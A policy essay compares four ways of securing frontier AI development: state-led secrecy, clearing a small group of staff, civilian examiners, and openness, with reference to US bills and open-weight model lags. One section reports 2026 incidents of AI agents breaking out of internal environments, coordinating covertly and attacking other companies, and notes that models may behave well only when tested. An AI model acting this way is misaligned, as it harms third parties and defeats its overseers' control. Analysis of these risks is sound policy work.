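Clearing the example developer's staff could cost hundreds of millions of dollars and drive away some of its best researchers, so a government should ask whether a lighter arrangement would work as well. Companies could build dangerous models under any of four designs. The government could impose full industrial security or lead the project itself. It could instead clear only the few people who handle the weights and run the riskiest tests. It could set civilian standards and send examiners into the companies. Or it could impose no secrecy and rely on openness and competition. Supporters of these designs disagree mainly about how long secrecy would delay rivals, whether thieves are a bigger danger than the models, and how far to trust the state.

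### Full industrial security or a state-led project

The best-known case for a state-led project is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He predicted that the US government would take charge of the most advanced AI by 2027 or 2028. He called it "an insane proposition" that officials would let a San Francisco start-up develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He expected an arrangement short of outright nationalisation. AI developers and cloud companies might form a joint venture with the government, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work with the Pentagon, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

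Aschenbrenner argues that no company can keep out a determined foreign intelligence service without the government's help. He also thinks a secure lead would make AI safer. If China were only weeks behind, an American developer that found a serious fault in its model would be afraid to stop and fix it. With a year's lead, it could spend some of that time on safety.

Arnold, a political scientist who has written books on the harms of government secrecy, reaches a similar conclusion about the most dangerous models. He compares the leading AI companies to "private nuclear facilities or bioweapons labs", and argues that requiring them to disclose their safety tests would do nothing to stop Chinese spies. He would leave low-risk models almost unregulated. For intermediate models, he would combine published safety evaluations with state-enforced secrecy for weights and new algorithms. High-risk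 models would need government-audited data centres, cleared staff and a new classification system covering the models and the methods for building them. The criteria for this top tier would include a model's ability to plan, act by itself and resist attempts to change its goals.

Arnold thinks a full Manhattan-style project may not be necessary. He would also have the government invest in the companies' security, which would reduce their costs.

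*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) calls the security of these companies "a national security responsibility, not a private business decision". That principle could justify clearances, but could equally justify sending government experts to help companies defend themselves.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, argued in 2024 against merging Western AI development into a single project. They thought a merger would concentrate power dangerously by removing the competitors that keep each developer in check. They were unsure it would improve security, since a single project would be easier to guard but also a more attractive target, and it might push China to race harder. Arnold's plan avoids some of these problems because several companies could hold clearances at once.

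Supporters of a state project can reply that it need not copy the citizenship rule, which causes much of the damage to a developer's workforce. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he led the Manhattan Project team that started the first nuclear reactor in December 1942. But the project also admitted Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team and passed the project's secrets to the Soviet Union. The US government accepted the risk of admitting foreign-born scientists during the war because it badly needed them, and an AI project might face the same choice.

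### Clearing only the people closest to the weights

A lighter design would clear only staff who could do exceptional damage. Few people have proposed this as a complete system, but parts of it have support. Khawam and Schnabel's graded vetting works on this principle, and the NSA reportedly wanted AI companies to confine code-breaking research to a small team. In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), Mitch, Malone and colleagues suggest giving developers more access to the government's vetting programmes and to its penetration testers, who break into a system to find its weaknesses.

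The appeal is that the government would concentrate on the few people who could steal the model. At the example developer, 80 people can copy the weights or disable safeguards. If another 40 run the riskiest tests, clearing these 120 people at the Secret level would cost about $38 million on the earlier assumptions, compared with $253 million for all 800. The government could also check them against intelligence files that no private investigator can see.

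This has two problems. Researchers outside the group would still know the company's training methods, which a rival could use. And if half of the 120 are foreign citizens, ordinary clearances would exclude 60 people, perhaps including the designers of the safeguards.

The second problem is easier to solve because the citizenship rule applies to clearances for classified information. An agency could vet a Canadian engineer and advise the company without granting a clearance. Protecting training methods would require either clearing more people or limiting what each researcher knows, and both would slow the work. Vetting also cannot stop a company from publishing its own weights, so this design needs a separate rule on release.

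### Civilian standards with examiners inside the firm

#### RAND's comparison of security regimes

Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts in AI and cybersecurity. They found that a successful regime needs a capable organisation in charge, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and penalties or benefits that make compliance worthwhile. If any of these is weak, more companies ignore the rules.

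The table shows their ratings of four possible arrangements for AI.

| Arrangement | How it would work | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department would regulate all high-risk developers | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers would have to meet security standards to sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
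| Industry certification | A consortium would set standards and certify companies that joined | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Companies would choose their own practices and could use government intelligence, testing and vetting | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements of how many thefts each arrangement prevents, but they suggest that a government could demand strong security without classifying anything. Under the strictest arrangement, a developer would register its model and submit a security plan. Inspectors would visit, and government hackers would test its defences. The institute could impose rising penalties and eventually suspend the developer's operations. Mitch and colleagues think this arrangement has the best chance of enforcing protection against hostile states, although they expect it to cost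 companies the most.

Authorisation for federal use is the option most like the National Industrial Security Program, because a company could avoid either set of rules by refusing government work. The example developer has no government contract, so this option would not cover its dangerous model.

A civilian regime also needs lasting support in Congress. A federal anti-terrorism programme covered chemical plants for more than fifteen years, until Congress let its legal authority lapse in July 2023.

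#### Examiners on site

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper, would put federal examiners inside the companies that build the most advanced models. It compares the examiners to the Pentagon staff who work in contractors' factories and to the officials who oversee big banks and nuclear plants. The examiners would have full access to buildings and models and would review safeguards during development, but they could not interfere with business decisions or a model's output about politics.

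The examiners would work from a public hazard scale. The national laboratories and other agencies would define levels of danger for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and match each level with safeguards. The idea comes from biosafety levels, under which a laboratory that handles Ebola needs much stricter protection than one that handles a common gut bacterium. The paper proposes having the scale ready within six months. That seems very ambitious, because AI developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it, whereas biologists usually know which organism they are handling.

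The paper's third part covers AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions. Suppliers would have to test their systems independently and disclose known risks, and a company that knowingly hid a serious risk could be liable for the resulting harm. Existing law can protect military contractors from such liability.

Putting examiners in a company does not guarantee that they will act in time. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, and the Federal Reserve later admitted that those supervisors had not pushed hard enough for fixes. AI examiners would also need rare skills, and companies could easily hire them away. Supporters of using examiners can reply that the bank's examiners found many of the problems, so the remedy is to give examiners deadlines and the power to halt dangerous activity.

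#### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major bills along these lines, but none had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block a dangerous model. The bills differ in who would test the models and against what standards.

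The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft by two Democrats and one Republican, is closest to the on-site design. Government evaluators would work inside companies and test models before the company used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The government could also limit how fast a company's capabilities grew and require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

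Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent organisations for checks. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July version, summarised by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), would have required the government to license these organisations and imposed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, but Trahan has since revised the bill.

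The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not begin until 18 months after it became law.

Other proposals overlap with these:

- In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed making developers join a federal evaluation programme before selling advanced AI, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). A year later they were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill, reports Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.
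- In September 2026 Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let officials block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- In October Senator Maria Cantwell set out six principles that included mandatory standards and continuous independent testing, as Stiffler (2026), in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*, describes.
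- Anthropic circulated a draft of its own. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now.

Whether federal law should override state rules has been one of the main disputes. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls for one federal statute to replace state rules, describing a patchwork of them as "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and its allies had asked Congress to set minimum requirements and let states go further. The three major bills leave stronger state laws in place.

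A strict federal law may not pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state AI bills had failed, while modest ones that copied existing industry practice had become law. A federal law that only copied industry practice would do little to protect a model against a foreign state, because no company has shown that its current practices can provide that protection.

### No secrecy regime

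Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a popular argument against keeping models closed in July 2024, when his company published the weights of Llama 3.1. He wrote that "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy" for America's adversaries, so closed models would leave a few large companies and foreign governments with the best AI, while universities and small businesses went without. He also thought open models would be safer, because more people could examine them and no single company would control them.

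Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued more broadly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that trying to stop the spread of AI would concentrate it in a few hands and leave society fragile, because its safety would depend on the restrictions working. They would rather strengthen defences that work regardless of who has a model, such as better software security and closer screening of orders for dangerous biological materials.

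A developer that misjudges a model and publishes it cannot take it back. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the need for stronger safeguards for irreversible release among ten gaps in the rules. Supporters of openness can answer that defenders also gain from the model and that other companies will soon publish something similar. That is a good answer for an ordinary model, but a much weaker one for a model that can attack power grids before their operators have time to repair the flaws. Zuckerberg himself wrote in 2025 that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

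A government could reject secrecy and still regulate AI. It could require safety tests, hold developers liable for harm and make critical companies fix their software. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes such requirements, but also recommends getting advanced AI to defenders quickly, during what it calls a temporary "defender's window". Quick access for defenders is also one of the main arguments for openness, though the paper does not endorse publishing every model.

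### How long secrecy would delay rivals

The value of secrecy depends on how soon someone else could build the same thing. In the blog post *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, take to catch up with closed ones. For each open-weight model, he found the day when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of benchmarks.

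On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measurements give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index of general capability. In October it put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months, which is more relevant to a model that companies want to keep secret because of its hacking ability. An older analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found gaps of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, possibly because developers can train, deliberately or not, on public questions.

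Suppose the example developer's model is three months ahead of anything on sale on 1 February 2027, the day DCSA accepts the developer's sponsorship request in the earlier timetable. If rivals start selling equivalent closed models on 1 May and open-weight models follow 93 days later, anyone could download an equivalent model on 2 August. If open-weight models took six to seven months to follow, that would happen in November. The developer would get its facility clearance around 1 October 2027, and its average employee would get a Secret clearance in mid-April 2028. The ordinary clearance process would therefore be too slow to protect this model, unless Congress imposed secrecy first and let existing staff continue working.

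Raschka's gap does not directly measure the delay secrecy would cause. Rivals can train on a public model's answers and learn from its success that the goal is achievable. Hiding the model completely would deny them both advantages, so the developer's lead might last longer. Aschenbrenner argues that better protection for training methods in particular would widen the American lead, because China could otherwise obtain them through espionage. But a foreign company may have a strong closed model before anyone publishes an open one. Secrecy might therefore keep a capability from criminals for considerably longer than from the Chinese government.

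A few months could still be valuable if defenders used them well. One report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. Defenders with early access to a stronger model could find more flaws, but they would have to install the fixes quickly, because a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was.

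Secrecy therefore makes most sense as a temporary measure tied to a plan for fixing things. Little evidence supports a permanent American monopoly on a general capability. A system that takes a year to start would also waste most of the delay it was meant to create.

### Models that misbehave inside the company

Most industrial security rules assume that the danger comes from people who want the secret, but in several incidents in 2026, models acted in ways nobody had asked for. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems, according to OpenAI. The company was testing them with reduced safeguards, but nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies from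 supposedly secure internal environments, and that OpenAI's agents had communicated with each other beforehand.

Security clearances for every engineer would not have prevented this, because no engineer was disloyal. An isolated network would have helped more, because the agents could not have reached Hugging Face if the isolation had held. But it would not have protected OpenAI's own research systems, which would presumably have been on the same network. An agent that sabotages safety research or hides a flaw in the next model can do serious damage without sending anything outside the network.

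Civilian rules could deal with this more directly. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal use, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have made large developers report catastrophic risks from such use. ARI and its allies asked the Senate for independent evaluation before internal use, and the British committee wants enforceable rules on containment. These measures depend on tests that can detect dangerous behaviour, and a capable model might behave well because it recognises a test. Examiners who watch a company's agents over many months would be more likely to notice a problem than a team that visits for a week.

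Secrecy makes independent checking harder but not impossible. In 1990 the physicist Sidney Drell led a panel that examined the safety of American nuclear weapons for the House Armed Services Committee. Its members had access to classified data and published an unclassified report recommending improvements. The managers of a classified AI project could invite similar reviewers. Congress would have to require such reviews in advance, since managers of a project with a dangerous fault would have reason not to invite them.

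### Whether the state can be trusted with sole access

Under the most extreme version of the first design, only the government and its chosen contractors could use the strongest models. Officials with sole control of a model that can break into almost any computer could use it against foreign armies, but also against journalists, political opponents or a company that had annoyed them. They would need fewer willing employees than past governments did, because AI agents could do much of the work.

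Aschenbrenner replies that private control may be worse, because a chief executive with sole control of superintelligence would not be accountable to voters or a constitution, whereas a government has courts, elections and a military chain of command. This argument is strong if only one organisation can have the technology. In 2026, however, several companies had models of roughly similar strength, so the choice was not yet between one president and one chief executive.

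The government's recent conduct gives some reason for caution. ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the government's unpublished framework for reviewing models. Officials may have had good reasons for each decision, but outsiders cannot tell whether they treated companies equally, and full classification would make this even harder to judge.

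When Congress put the civilian Atomic Energy Commission in charge of nuclear weapons technology after the Second World War, it set up a joint committee to supervise the commission. The law required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and the committee became one of the most powerful in Congress. But the committee also promoted the nuclear industry and did much of its work in secret, and Congress abolished it in 1977. A similar committee for AI would give elected politicians real knowledge of a secret project, but it might come to identify with the project it was supposed to check.

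The civilian design requires less trust because it separates the power to stop a model from the power to use it. An examiner can block the example developer's release without giving the NSA a copy of the weights. The unsigned policy paper limits examiners to national security, but does not explain who would stop an administration from interpreting that term too broadly. A published standard, a written decision and a right of appeal would help prevent this, as would keeping the examiners in a different agency from the people who want to use the model.

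The designs can also be combined. Congress could adopt civilian standards for every frontier developer, require government vetting for the people with the most dangerous access, and make restrictions on release expire unless new tests justified them. At the example developer, 120 people would need government vetting and the other 680 with access to the model would not, which would give up some protection against theft. But the developer would keep many more of its foreign researchers, and outsiders could examine how officials used their power.

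### Scoring the designs

The scores below are judgements about a plausible version of each design, taken by itself. The first design includes the ordinary citizenship rule and a statute that covers privately trained models. The second has no separate rule on release, and the third resembles the SAFE AI Act. Misuse means harm by outsiders who obtain or use the model. Speed covers how soon the design could begin and how much it would delay the developer's work.

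| Test | Full industrial security or a state-led project | Clearances for a small group | Civilian standards with examiners | No secrecy regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Good: covers staff, buildings, computers and training methods | Fair: protects the weights better than the methods | Fair: could be good if the standards were strict enough to stop hostile states | Poor: each company decides how much to spend, and published weights need no thief |
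| Misuse | Good for some months: outsiders cannot use the model until a rival releases an equivalent | Poor: the company may still release the model | Good: the regulator can block a release or require safeguards | Poor: nobody can recall published weights, although defenders can use them too |
| Misbehaviour | Fair: isolation can contain a model, but clearances apply only to people | Poor: vetted staff can still lose control of an agent | Fair: examiners test models before internal use, but tests can miss hidden behaviour | Poor: outsiders can study published models, but nobody has to check internal ones |
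| Talent | Poor: excludes half of the example developer's 800 people with access to the weights | Fair: excludes about 60 people, or fewer if the government vets foreign staff | Good: has no citizenship rule | Good: leaves hiring to the company |
| Openness | Poor: makes methods and test results secret | Fair: most staff can still publish, but the riskiest findings stay secret | Fair: the rules are public, but some test results would be secret | Good: researchers can publish and study models freely |
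| Speed | Poor: needs a new statute, and then clearances take many months | Fair: 120 cases are few, but each could still take more than six months | Fair: emergency orders could begin almost at once, but most rules would take 18 months | Good: requires no new law or approval |
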